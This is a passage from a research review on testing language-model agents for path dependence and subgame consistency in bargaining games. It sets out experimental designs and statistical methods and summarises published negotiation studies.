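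Anchoring on a number already in the context is a narrower version of this. It is easy to confuse with reciprocity, because both could lead player 2 to make a low counteroffer after rejecting an offer of 10. An experimenter can separate them by describing the same proposal as either "player 1 offered you 10" or "player 1 demanded 90". Reciprocity predicts the same counteroffer to both, since they are equally insulting, while anchoring predicts different counteroffers because the numbers differ. Adding an irrelevant number to the context, such as the session number, would further test for anchoring.

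A steady sequence of concessions is harder to interpret, because it is both a pattern in the text and real evidence about how the opponent bargains. One way to separate the two is to give the model the same information in prose, without the list of numbers. If its offers stay the same under every such rewording, and irrelevant numbers have no effect, surface patterns are unlikely to be why earlier offers change later ones. The influence of surface patterns is a hypothesis based on how the models learn, so its importance in bargaining has to be measured.

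### Telling the explanations apart

The size of the rejected demand is one of the most useful things to vary, because the explanations predict opposite effects. If a demand for 90 out of 100 is better evidence of toughness than a demand for 60, learning makes player 2 more generous after the 90. Li's condition has the same effect. A player 2 who rejected the demand for 60 turned down 40, and so needs 40 of the remaining 50. One who rejected the demand for 90 turned down only 10, so needs only 10 and can give more away. Reciprocity, by contrast, makes player 2 less generous after the 90.

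If the counteroffers were the same after both demands, that would be evidence against simple versions of learning and reciprocity, and a habit of responding to any rejection in the same way would look more plausible. But learning and reciprocity have opposite effects on the counteroffer, so they could also cancel out. An experimenter would need to remove one of them, for example by bringing in a new opponent or letting a lottery choose the demand, before drawing strong conclusions from identical counteroffers. The violations of subgame consistency that Binmore and colleagues found in 2002 do not on their own show which mechanism is responsible, since several of them could produce such violations.

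| Explanation | Counteroffer after a demand for 90 instead of 60 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the opponent | More generous, if 90 is better evidence of toughness | The same reaction when a stranger takes over |
| Commitment by rejection | More generous, because player 2 turned down less | Settling for less than the refused offer, in value (Li) or as a share (Fershtman and Seidmann) |
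| Reciprocity | Less generous | The same reaction when a lottery chose the demand |
| Habit | The same, if the habit is a response to any rejection | The same behaviour after very different practice |
| Pattern continuation | Depends on the numbers and wording in the context | No change when the wording or irrelevant numbers change |

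## How to test an AI agent for path dependence

The basic test compares an agent's offers when its context contains a history h, such as a rejected offer, with its offers in the same game when the context contains none. The effect of the history is

effect(h) = mean offer in the continuation game after h − mean offer in the same game with no history

If an agent offers 30 per cent of the remaining sum after a rejection and 38 per cent when the game is played on its own, the effect is −8 percentage points. This test adapts the design that Binmore and colleagues used with people. Because the experimenter controls the agent's context, they can also split the effect into parts.

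One test uses the two-stage game over 100 with a discount factor of 0.5. A simple program plays player 1 and opens by offering 10. The agent plays player 2, and the experimenter measures what share of the remaining 50 it offers to player 1. Each run starts with an empty context and belongs to one of five groups, or arms.

| Arm | What the context contains when the agent makes its offer |
|---|---|
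| Game alone | The rules of an ultimatum game over 50 |
| Own rejection | The rules of the two-stage game, the offer of 10 and the agent's own refusal |
| Replay | The same record, but supplied by the experimenter |
| Neutral text | Unrelated text as long as that record, then the rules of the ultimatum game |
| State summary | A statement that this is the last stage, that 50 of the original 100 remain and that the agent proposes |

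The difference between the own-rejection arm and the game alone is the overall effect. It combines the effects of a longer context, the loss of half the money, player 1's insulting offer and the agent's refusal of it. Comparing neutral text with the game alone shows whether extra text changes offers by itself. Comparing the replay with neutral text shows what the content of the record adds.

In the state-summary arm, the agent learns that an earlier stage took place and that the sum used to be 100, but not what anyone offered. If offers in this arm differ from those in the stand-alone game, the agent may be judging its share against the original 100. A difference between the summary and replay arms suggests that the rejected offer itself affected the agent's behavior. However, in repeated routing games, *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) found that agents played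 closer to equilibrium when they received a suitable summary of past play than when they received the full chat history. Offers may therefore differ because the summary is easier to use, not because it leaves out the rejected offer.

A language model with fixed weights and settings gives the same probabilities for its next answer whenever the context is identical, whoever wrote it. If the agent behaves differently after its own rejection than after a replayed one, either the texts differ or the runs that reached the second stage are not typical of all runs. The texts often differ because the model's earlier reasoning stays in the context after its own rejection but is missing from the replay. The comparison would mean something different for a person, who is in a different state after refusing an offer than after reading about a refusal.

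### What can distort the comparison

Only runs in which the agent rejects the 10 reach the second stage, so the selection problem from human experiments can also arise here. With a model, it would probably arise because the experimenter uses several wordings of the instructions.

Suppose that under a blunt wording the agent rejects the opening offer 90 per cent of the time and always offers 20 per cent of the remaining sum, with or without a history. Under a polite wording it rejects 30 per cent of the time and always offers 40 per cent. With equal numbers of runs, its average offer in the stand-alone game is 30 per cent. After a rejection the average is

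(0.9 × 20 + 0.3 × 40) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 25 per cent

The history has no effect under either wording, but it appears to lower offers by 5 points because three quarters of the runs that reach the second stage used the blunt wording. The experimenter can avoid this error by comparing the arms within each wording and then weighting the wordings equally.

Replay avoids the selection problem because every run reaches the second stage. But the record may contain moves that the agent would not have made. If an agent accepts 40 nearly every time, a transcript that shows it refusing 40 may lead it to keep playing an unusually tough bargainer. The experimenter should first measure how often the agent rejects each opening offer, and rely mainly on replays of common rejections. *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (2025) observes that people experience history in a fixed order, whereas an agent's history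 is data that someone can filter, reorder or curate. In its experiments, the agents' play depended on how the experimenters organised that history.

The arms can also differ by accident. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, entered five agents in GLEE, a competition in language-based economic games, and used four of them for randomised trials. On the final day, the bargaining ratings of all five moved together because the pool of opponents had shifted, although the agents' play had not changed. An experimenter who ran one arm on Monday and another on Friday could mistake such a change for an effect of history, so it is safer to run all the arms in random order over the same period. Galat and Rizoiu also checked what the agents had done against the design and found three faults in how their software assigned the agents' behaviour. Saving the exact context of every run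 makes such checks possible.

A less obvious problem is that the model may recognise the game. The ultimatum game appears in many textbooks, and a model that repeats a textbook answer will make the same offer in every arm of the test. It will then pass without having considered the situation.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) shows how common this kind of unresponsiveness can be. It gave twelve models a fixed schedule of ultimatum offers and changed the payoff for rejecting them. Only one model set its rejection threshold where the new payoff implied. Three had no threshold, and one of these took 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in each of 540 games. Another model had a threshold only when the payoffs changed, and set it at the typical human value instead of the one the payoffs implied.

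The test therefore needs games in which the familiar answer is wrong. Suppose that if player 1 refuses the agent's offer, player 1 receives 30 and the agent receives nothing. The agent should then offer at least 30 of the 50, more than an even split and far more than the textbook minimum. If its offers do not change in response, finding no effect of history is only weak evidence that the agent is free of path dependence.

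*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had the same problem in investment games. Its agents' play matched the known solution so closely that the main games could not show whether they were following the stated payoffs or recalling the answer. A further study reversed the correct choice at some decision points, which could separate the two explanations wherever play reached those points.

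### Removing reasonable inference

A shift in offers may also be sensible, because a rejected offer can carry information. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a competition agent that deliberately uses this information. Once an opponent has rejected an amount, the agent's later offers must be higher. The test above would correctly detect path dependence in this agent, but it would be odd to call the behaviour inconsistent.

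How much a rejected offer reveals about an opponent is uncertain. Galat and Rizoiu tried a model of later play that accounted for the rejected offer. It did no better in bargaining than their existing method, which gave more weight to recent games, and they dropped it. Rejected offers may have revealed little about those opponents, or the existing method may already have captured that information.

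Some theorists would allow an agent to draw inferences from earlier moves even when it knows the opponent's payoffs. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes a solution called Historical Equilibrium, in which each move reveals something about a player's complete plan. Players therefore keep learning from earlier moves, unlike players who use backward induction. To get a result that is inconsistent under both theories, an experimenter has to leave the agent nothing to infer from those moves.

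One way to test for path dependence is to replace the opponent after the rejection and tell the agent. The agent might still infer something about opponents in general from the first player's greed, so the instructions should add that the new player comes from a different group or that the experimenter chose the opening offer by lottery. The new opponent must also be the same kind of player as the old one, human or AI. The agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* normally offers at least 37 per cent of the sum to a human, 26 per cent to another agent and 32 per cent when it does not know which it faces. A language model may respond to such labels too, so a change from "player" to "computer" between arms of the experiment could be mistaken for an effect of history.

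A stronger method is to tell the agent exactly how its opponent decides. For example, the instructions can say that the opponent is a computer program that accepts any offer meeting a minimum, which it draws at random from the whole numbers 0 to 20 after the first stage. An offer of 20 out of 50 is then certain to succeed and leaves the agent 30. An offer of 15 leaves it 35 but succeeds only 16 times in 21, for an average of about 27. An agent that wants as many points as possible should therefore offer 20, whatever happened earlier. Since 20 is not an even split, an agent that divides equally out of habit would make a visible error.

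If the effect of history persists after both changes, learning about the opponent is an unlikely explanation. If it disappears, learning could explain the effect, but so could retaliation, because an agent may have no wish to retaliate against a stranger or a random-number generator.

However, the agent might not use the information in its instructions. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the correct probabilities for each type of opponent they might face. This closed only 1 per cent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and those of a near-optimal policy, and it made GPT-4o-mini's results worse. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 the opponent's actual type closed the whole gap. It is therefore better to state the opponent's rule plainly than to give a table of probabilities. The experimenter can also ask copies of the agent,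 in separate runs, how likely a given offer is to succeed. If their answers still depend on the rejected offer, the instruction has not worked.

### Which parts of the past an agent needs

The test assumes that the remaining game is the same after each history, but it can differ even when the sum and the rules match. TERMS-Bench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, makes this problem easy to see because every detail of the opponent is known. A model negotiates a price over several rounds with a simulated buyer or seller that has a hidden reservation price (the worst price it will accept), a hidden degree of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance.

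One might expect a good negotiator to need only the current offers and an estimate of these hidden traits. Zhang and colleagues found that their near-optimal policy needed more:

- who made the opening offer;
- the agent's last three offers, and how far and how fast it has recently conceded;
- the simulated party's last two offers.

Some of these matter because of the rules. A buyer may not lower its bid, for instance, so its last bid limits its next one. Others matter because the simulated party reacts to the path. Suppose prices can range over 1,000 and the buyer's current bid is 400. One of the more reactive sellers, set to be aggressive and of medium urgency, asks 800 and would accept no less than 500. If the buyer has stayed at 400, the seller's formula lowers its price by 16 per cent of the distance to 500, so it asks about 752 next. If the buyer climbed to 400 in steps of 100, the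 seller responds to these fast concessions by staying at 800, apart from some random variation.

The two histories end with the same bid and asking price, but a buyer should not treat them alike. To test for inconsistency, an experimenter needs an opponent whose responses don't depend on the path, or histories that match in every feature the opponent responds to. TERMS-Bench provides neither, because it is designed to find where models lose money. But an experimenter could adapt it by setting the opponent's sensitivity to recent concessions to zero and revealing the opponent's hidden traits.

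### Recording offers apart from messages

Researchers studying offers need to know what each offer was, and free conversation often leaves this unclear. If an agent writes "others have paid 20, but I could imagine 30", it might be offering 30, or it might not be making an offer yet. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, avoided this problem in a simulator they used to both compare and train models. Their agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands that the surrounding software carries out. One command makes a binding offer, another accepts or rejects the opponent's offer, and a third sends a non-binding message. The software can then calculate every concession without interpreting prose.

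Errors in interpreting free text can change a test's result. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) compared unstructured negotiations with ones that followed a fixed format. Agents using the fixed format always reached agreement. An early analysis suggested that agents did much worse without it, but after the researchers corrected errors in how their program detected agreements, they found that one model had reached agreement in about 97 per cent of its unstructured negotiations.

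Such errors are especially harmful in a test of path dependence because they may be more common in some arms than in others. The replay arm puts an old offer of 10 into the conversation. If the agent repeats that number before naming its own, a poorly written program may record 10 as the new offer, and the data will then show anchoring that did not occur.

Separate records also let the experimenter hold the messages constant while changing the offers. If a rejected offer comes with a rude message in one arm and no message in another, the test can't separate the effect of the offer from that of the words. In TERMS-Bench, the simulated party's words never affect its prices. All 13 models still captured less of the available gain when the party's messages revealed its stance than when they were noncommittal, with the same pricing behaviour in both cases. The losses ranged from about 1 to 6 per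 cent of the gain, and for nine models the uncertainty range excluded zero.

The agent's instructions can also interfere with the test. Bergemann and colleagues advised their agents to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions. That is reasonable advice for a negotiator, but an agent that follows it will base its offers on its earlier ones because it was told to.

### Finished games and fixed payoffs

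Another arm tests for spillover. The agent first completes a separate game in which a lottery gives it 80 or 20 points, then plays the ultimatum game over 50 points with a new opponent. The instructions say the first game is over and its points are safe. The useful comparison is between the 80-point and 20-point runs, because their contexts have the same length and differ by only one number. Since a lottery set the payoff, the agent has learned nothing about how other players bargain. An agent that maximizes its expected points should make the same offer in both cases, though a risk-averse agent might reasonably take bigger chances after winning 80.

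To test truncation consistency, the experimenter has the agent play player 1, who makes the opening offer on how to divide 100. In half the runs, a rejection leads to a second stage, and in the other half it ends the game and pays each player a fixed amount equal to their average earnings from that stage. The experimenter repeats both versions with several second-stage sums and measures how much the opening offer rises as rejection becomes more valuable to player 2.

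Suppose second stages over 30, 50 and 70 give player 2 an average of 18, 30 and 42. The agent might respond as follows:

| Value of rejection to player 2 | Opening offer with fixed payoffs | Opening offer with a real second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25 | 32 |
| 30 | 36 | 36 |
| 42 | 47 | 40 |

The offer rises by 0.92 points for every point that rejection is worth when payoffs are fixed, but by only 0.33 when there is a real second stage. Testing only the middle case would have shown no difference, so the slopes are more informative than a single comparison.

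The experimenter can rule out risk aversion as the explanation by drawing the payoff after a rejection from actual second-stage results, so that both versions are equally risky.

A flatter slope is a failure of truncation consistency, but it may come from difficulty in working out payoffs rather than any special attitude towards further bargaining. In Evans and Prokopenko's model, a player's capacity for reasoning declines with each step ahead, so it makes more errors deeper in the game. Such a player responds less to payoffs it has to work out than to payoffs it can read. Telling the agent what the second stage is worth on average would help to test this explanation. If the slope then rises to match the one with fixed payoffs, the agent probably had trouble calculating the value.

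### How many runs the test needs

Agents' answers vary from run to run, so a small difference between arms may be chance. The number of runs needed in each arm is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / shift)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of the chosen size. If offers have a standard deviation of 15 points and the experimenter wants to detect a 5-point shift, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 9, or about 141 independent runs per arm. Detecting a 3-point shift takes 392 runs per arm.

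More ambitious questions require more runs. Comparing four arms with the game alone creates four chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the requirement to about 201 runs per arm. Testing whether an effect shrinks when the agent knows its opponent's rule takes about 282 runs in each of four arms to detect a 5-point change, because the test compares two differences, each with its own random error.

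Independence is the difficult requirement, because 141 runs of one prompt are not equivalent to 141 people. The runs show precisely how the model responds to that prompt, but not how it would respond to a different wording. At a temperature of zero, where the model always chooses its most likely continuation, repeated runs may add no information. Zhang and colleagues used this setting with one run per negotiation, and got their variation from 1,800 different negotiations.

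Suppose an experimenter writes ten versions of the prompt for each arm and runs each version 14 times. If runs of the same version have a correlation of 0.3, the 140 runs in an arm contain about as much information as 140 / (1 + 13 × 0.3), or 29, independent runs. Using the same ten versions in every arm helps, because any amount a version adds to all offers cancels out when the arms are compared. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from variation between versions in the effect of history, and reducing it requires more versions.

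*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* provides a suitable method. It set its games in 32 domains and ran its statistical tests on one total per domain instead of on single runs. If a treatment has no effect, each domain's difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test randomly flips the signs of these differences 9,999 times and counts how often the resulting total is as large as the real one.

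Averages in points can mislead when offers are close to zero, since an offer cannot fall below it. A regression on log-odds handles this better. If s is the share the agent offers, the model is

log(s / (1 − s)) = a + b × (1 with the history, 0 without) + an adjustment for each version of the prompt

A coefficient b of 0.4 would raise an offer of 40 per cent to almost 50 per cent, but an offer of 10 per cent to only 14 per cent. Predicted offers always stay between 0 and 100 per cent. An offer of exactly zero has no log-odds, so the experimenter should use fractional logit, a version of the regression that models the average share, instead of transforming each offer separately.

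Neither method replaces looking at the individual offers, because an average can hide path dependence. If an agent always offers 40 per cent without a history, but after a rejection offers 30 per cent half the time and 50 per cent the other half, the average effect of the rejection is zero even though every offer changed. In the hold-up games, all but two offers were 0 or 1, the two equilibrium offers, so counting how often agents chose each was more informative than any average.

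### The nearest published test

No published study appears to have run this full set of comparisons on AI agents in a bargaining game. A comparison of two-turn and three-turn games on NegotiationArena, a platform for language-model negotiators, is closer to bargaining than most of the evidence but is only one part of the set. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest match in method. It studied groups of 50 agents running on GPT-5 or Qwen3-Plus. In each of six rounds, every agent saw a price and decided whether to join a shared project that became more valuable as more agents joined. In equilibrium, the number who join depends on the current price and not on earlier ones. The researchers therefore presented the same six prices in different orders and varied how many past rounds the agents could see.

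When prices rose steadily and the agents' payoffs depended only weakly on each other, seeing three past rounds reduced GPT-5's typical error from 6.2 participants to 0.8. When prices rose and fell by shrinking amounts and payoffs depended strongly on each other, the error was about 14 with three or six rounds of history, no better than in a separate baseline without history. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were extending trends in the record more than reasoning about the game.

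Their figures make this less certain. In the other irregular sequence, where the jumps grew larger, three rounds of history cut the error from 17.2 to 3.3 when payoffs depended weakly on each other. When agents saw no history, the error still ranged from 6.2 to 17.2 depending on the order of the prices, which should not have mattered. Something other than visible history must have caused that difference, perhaps random variation between runs. Differences between the orders are therefore hard to attribute to history unless repeated runs show how large the random variation is.

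The agents also had a good reason to look at the past. Without history, they joined too often at high prices and too rarely at low ones, so earlier turnout contained information about how the others would behave. The same objection applies to *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025). It reports that language-model agents violate the principle that history is irrelevant in games where a choice is worth more when others make it too. That principle assumes everyone expects equilibrium play. An agent that expects the others to keep making the same mistakes does better by using the record.

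## What language-model agents do after a rejection

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing subgame consistency by giving GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) the same last decision in two different games. That model is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The design is still unusual, because most studies of bargaining agents record what happens in a negotiation and don't compare it with play in the same remaining game reached another way.

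### The same decision at the end of two games

In both games, two players divided 10 units. The first was a standard ultimatum game, which takes two turns. In the second, player 2 responded to player 1's proposal with a counteroffer, which player 1 accepted or rejected on the third turn. The player with the last turn had the same choice in both games, to accept the offer or leave both players with nothing. The researchers set this last offer to every amount from 0 to 10 and ran 20 trials with each.

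GPT-4 accepted almost every offer above zero in the two-turn game, but in the three-turn game it accepted less often as the offer got smaller. Twenty trials at each amount give only a rough estimate (a true acceptance rate of 50 per cent could easily produce an observed rate anywhere from 30 to 70), but the two patterns were plainly different.

Resentment could explain this, since in the three-turn game player 2 has just turned down player 1's proposal. A constant dislike of unequal splits can't explain it, because it would have led to the same refusals in the two-turn game. Learning about the opponent can't explain it either, because the game ends with the decision, so the decider earns the same amount from accepting whatever the opponent is like.

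But the games differed in more than the rejection. The decider in the three-turn game was player 1, who starts with all the money, so a low offer may have looked like a loss. GPT-4 also sometimes named the ultimatum game in its written reasoning. Bianchi and colleagues think it may have memorised the rule that one should accept anything above zero, and failed to apply it once the game looked unfamiliar. If so, the three-turn refusals show how GPT-4 behaved without a textbook answer, and the rejection itself may have had no effect. A third game, in which player 1 starts with the money but player 2 makes the first proposal, would have helped to separate these explanations. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 played the last decision differently inside a larger game, which is what subgame inconsistency means, but weak evidence that being rejected was the cause.

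A three-stage game with discounting would be harder for an agent to answer from memory. Suppose two players divide 100, and each stage of delay multiplies the value of money by 0.6 for player 1 and by 0.4 for player 2. In the last stage player 1 can take all 100, which is worth 60 to it one stage earlier. In the second stage player 2 must therefore offer 60, leaving 40 for itself. That 40 is worth 16 to player 2 in the first stage, so player 1 should open by offering 16 and keep 84. If player 2 rejects the opening offer, it should counteroffer 60, whether it turned down 5 or 15. An agent working from habit might offer an even split instead, but player 1 should refuse 50 because waiting is worth 60 to it.

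### Nine models and a known solution

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models. They tested three models from each of three companies:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini;
- Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash;
- Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B.

In the game, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment, taking turns to make offers for up to ten rounds. Each knows both discount factors, and both get nothing if they never agree.

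Because the buyer has private information, Liang and Xu compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player acts optimally given its beliefs and updates them from the other player's moves by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In this equilibrium, if the buyer opens, the two sides agree immediately. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts, while a buyer with low demand refuses and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Bargaining lasts 1.25 rounds on average.

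A refusal is therefore evidence that demand is low, so a seller that changes its plans after one is playing correctly. The solution of this game includes some path dependence, whereas in the games with full information a rejected offer should change nothing.

The main results come from 2,160 self-play negotiations. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of them and captured 95.4 per cent of the largest possible joint profit. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, or about two refused offers per deal, compared with one refusal in every four deals in equilibrium. After discounting, the agents kept only 66.2 per cent of the possible profit, compared with 96.4 per cent in equilibrium.

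Stronger models did not settle sooner. Each company's top model took 3.25 rounds on average and its weakest took 2.75, although GPT-5.2 was quick at 2.68 and Qwen3-Max was the slowest at 3.75. Conversation did not explain the delay, since agents that could exchange only numbers took 3.15 rounds. Sellers usually opened by proposing about 60 units, which is halfway between the two levels of demand and suits neither kind of buyer. These opening offers did not explain the delay either, because negotiations took 2.99 rounds when the seller opened and 2.97 when the buyer did. When the buyer opened, the two sides tended to settle the quantity early and then haggle over the price.

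The agents did take some account of how delay would reduce their payoffs. They took an average of 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9, and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the instructions, the average rose to 4.02.

The agents took much less account of discounting when they divided the profit. Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7, with the seller's at 0.9, should cut the buyer's share from about 51 per cent to 25, but the average share hardly changed, from 51.5 per cent to 51.3. The share fell clearly only when the buyer's discount factor was 0.4, and then to 40 per cent rather than the predicted 13 or so. In Zwick and Mak's account, people's shares did not move in the predicted direction at all when delay shrank the sum.

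An extra refusal can leave an agent better off if the other side will respond with a better offer. With a discount factor of 0.9, a buyer who refuses 40 per cent of the profit needs only a slightly larger share in the next round to come out ahead. With a discount factor of 0.4, the same buyer would need more than the whole profit, so it could not come out ahead by refusing. Since most agents conceded when refused, an agent that expected concessions may have been right to hold out when delay reduced the profit only slightly.

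None of this establishes subgame inconsistency or even path dependence. Liang and Xu compared the agents' behavior with an equilibrium, but didn't compare how the agents played the same remaining game after different rejected offers. An agent that rejected the first two offers whatever they were, and then always made the same proposal, would produce much the same delay even though earlier offers had no effect on it.

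### Does the first offer shape the last?

The correlations between the first offer and the final contract are the more direct evidence in Liang and Xu's data. If the quantity or payment in the first offer still predicts the contract reached after two refusals, that offer may have had a lasting influence.

| Who opened | Buyers included | Correlation for quantity | Correlation for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
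| Buyer | All | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| Buyer | High demand | 0.349 | 0.687 |
| Buyer | Low demand | 0.310 | 0.628 |
| Seller | All | 0.164 | 0.381 |
| Seller | High demand | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Seller | Low demand | 0.269 | 0.478 |

Private information alone could produce a high correlation between first offers and final quantities. A buyer with high demand asks for a large quantity and ends up with one because it needs it, even if its first offer influenced no one.

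For quantity, this objection is close to decisive. When buyers made the opening offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand for 41.6. Their final contracts averaged 74.3 and 41.9 units, with standard deviations of 9.4 and 4.8. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.91 between the buyer's type (high or low) and the final quantity, almost exactly what Liang and Xu found between the opening and final quantities. Among buyers of the same type, the correlation between opening and final quantities falls to between 0.31 and 0.35, so the opening quantity accounts for only 10 to 12 per cent of the remaining variation.

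When the buyer opens, the seller accepts the first offer in equilibrium, so the opening and final terms are identical. Even a correlation near 1 between them would therefore have been consistent with rational play.

The correlation between opening and final payments is more robust, remaining at 0.63 to 0.69 among buyers of the same type. When the seller opens, it doesn't know the buyer's type, so its offer can't reflect the buyer's private information. Opening and final payments still correlate within each type, at 0.73 for high-demand buyers and 0.48 for low-demand buyers. Private information about demand therefore doesn't fully explain the correlation.

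The correlations between opening and final terms don't establish that the first offer affects the outcome, because they combine nine models that bargained very differently. In self-play, Qwen3-Max buyers took 91 per cent of the profit and GPT-5.2 buyers took 38 per cent. Suppose one model always opens at 2,800 and settles at 3,000, and another always opens at 3,200 and settles at 3,400. Their opening and final payments are perfectly correlated, even if neither model would settle at a different price after a different opening. Differences in patience could also produce a correlation, because both sides know the discount factors and can take them into account from the start. The average price per unit was about 45 when the buyer was the impatient one and 37 when the seller was. The samples also seem to include deals that closed on the first offer, where the opening and final terms are necessarily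 the same and there was no rejection.

To address these problems, Liang and Xu would need to calculate the correlations separately for each model, type and pair of discount factors, using only negotiations with at least one refusal. Even then, a seller might have good reason to respond to the buyer's opening offer, because it may carry information about the buyer's type, though not always honest information. A classifier applied to the buyers' messages and private reasoning labelled 64.7 per cent of low-demand buyers' turns as attempts to signal their type, and 13.8 per cent of high-demand buyers' turns as attempts to pose as low-demand buyers.

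An older correlation from NegotiationArena has the same weakness. Over 100 games between copies of GPT-4, Bianchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.716 between the seller's first price and the final price, which they attributed to anchoring. Because every game used the same model, differences between models can't explain the correlation. But the seller's cost, which only the seller knew, varied from 20 to 40 between games, and a seller with high costs has reason both to open high and to hold out for more.

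### Ruling out private information

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) has better data for answering the objection. Copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiated the sale of a car, covering ten terms such as price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side had a private, randomly drawn weight for each term's importance. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and was only weakly related to either side's weight on price.

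Those private weights could explain the correlation between the first and final prices only if they were strongly related to both. A weight that correlates with the final price at only 0.2, for example, can't by itself produce a correlation above 0.2 between the two prices. So private information about the importance of price is an unlikely explanation. The other nine terms might still matter, since an agent that wants a luxury interior may open with a higher price and expect to pay it. But this is better evidence than the correlations from Liang and Xu or NegotiationArena that an opening price persists for reasons other than private information.

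The surest way to test whether a rejected offer changes later bargaining is for the experimenter to set the opening price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) did this on a small scale. In its simulated market, a seller asked either $550 or $520 for a camera, and in a third version the buyer made the first offer. The simulator always sets the seller's first price above the most the buyer is willing to pay, so every sensible buyer would refuse it and reach the second stage. This avoids the selection problem that arises when only some kinds of agent get that far.

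| Buyer | Average price after asking $550 | Average price after asking $520 | Average price when the buyer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.6 | $432.1 | $422.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.2 | $455.4 | $434.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.4 | $476.0 | $485.6 |

Lowering the asking price by $30 lowered the final price by $12.50, $14.80 and $5.40, or 42, 49 and 18 per cent of the cut. Because the researchers set the asking price, the seller's private information can't have produced this pattern. Oh and colleagues conclude that buyers do better by making the first offer, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly worse when it did so.

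A simple bargaining habit could produce effects of this size. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4's offers closely followed the average of the last two prices on the table. If both sides always propose that average, the final price is one third of the way from the buyer's first bid to the seller's first price. A buyer who first bids 400 would pay 450 if the seller first asked for 550, and 440 if the seller first asked for 520, so a third of the difference in asking prices remains in the final price. An agent can bargain this way without estimating what the product is worth or what the other side will accept. However, nobody has checked whether the Gemini buyers did so.

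The camera experiment is the clearest evidence of path dependence in these studies, because a refused offer changes what happens later. It doesn't show subgame inconsistency, because the buyer doesn't know the seller's costs and may reasonably take a higher asking price as a sign of high costs. Telling the buyer the seller's costs would make that explanation much weaker. Oh and colleagues report no margins of error for these averages, and the smallest difference, $5.4, might be due to chance.

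### Offers that move the wrong way

After refusing an offer, language-model agents sometimes move away from the other side, when they would usually be expected to move closer or hold their position. Oh and colleagues describe a negotiation in which a buyer running on GPT-4o-mini offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and later went back to $480 and agreed. They regard this as instability rather than a tactic, because human offers usually move steadily towards a settlement.

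A falling bid could be a punishment for a stubborn seller, an attempt to look tough, or a lapse of attention. The paper presents a single example and no count, so we can't tell how common such reversals are or whether they follow some kinds of rejection more than others. GPT-4o-mini is also an unreliable bargainer in general. In Liang and Xu's self-play, 36.2 per cent of its agreements left one side with a loss, despite instructions to reject such deals. Some other studies, including TERMS-Bench and *Concession Bargaining*, could not have found reversals because their rules forbade them.

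Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-4 play a buyer who valued a product at about ten times what it cost to make. In 41 per cent of games, this buyer made a counteroffer higher than the seller's first price, compared with 11 per cent for an ordinary buyer. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference.

These are extreme cases of disadvantageous counteroffers, because the amount at stake had not shrunk and the buyer could have accepted the lower price. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 treated negotiation as meeting in the middle. If a seller asks 60 and the buyer would pay as much as 400, every price between the two is worse for the buyer than accepting 60. Such counteroffers are irrational, but they provide little evidence about subgame consistency, because GPT-4 might have made them after any history.

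### How fast agents give way

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared the timing of language models' concessions with human data. Four small OpenAI models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) each negotiated the price of a house with a copy of itself 100 times. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The human data came from an earlier experiment with the same house and limits.

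To describe each side's offers, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve,

y = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

where y is the offer in turn x. The parameter b sets how far the offers move in total, a how quickly they move, c when the fastest movement comes, and d the level at the centre of the curve. From this they calculated a concession-rigidity index,

index = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| · T)

where T is the number of turns. The fraction is roughly the part of the negotiation that the bargainer spends conceding quickly. A value near 1 means that nearly all the movement comes in one short burst, and a value near 0 means that it is spread over the whole negotiation.

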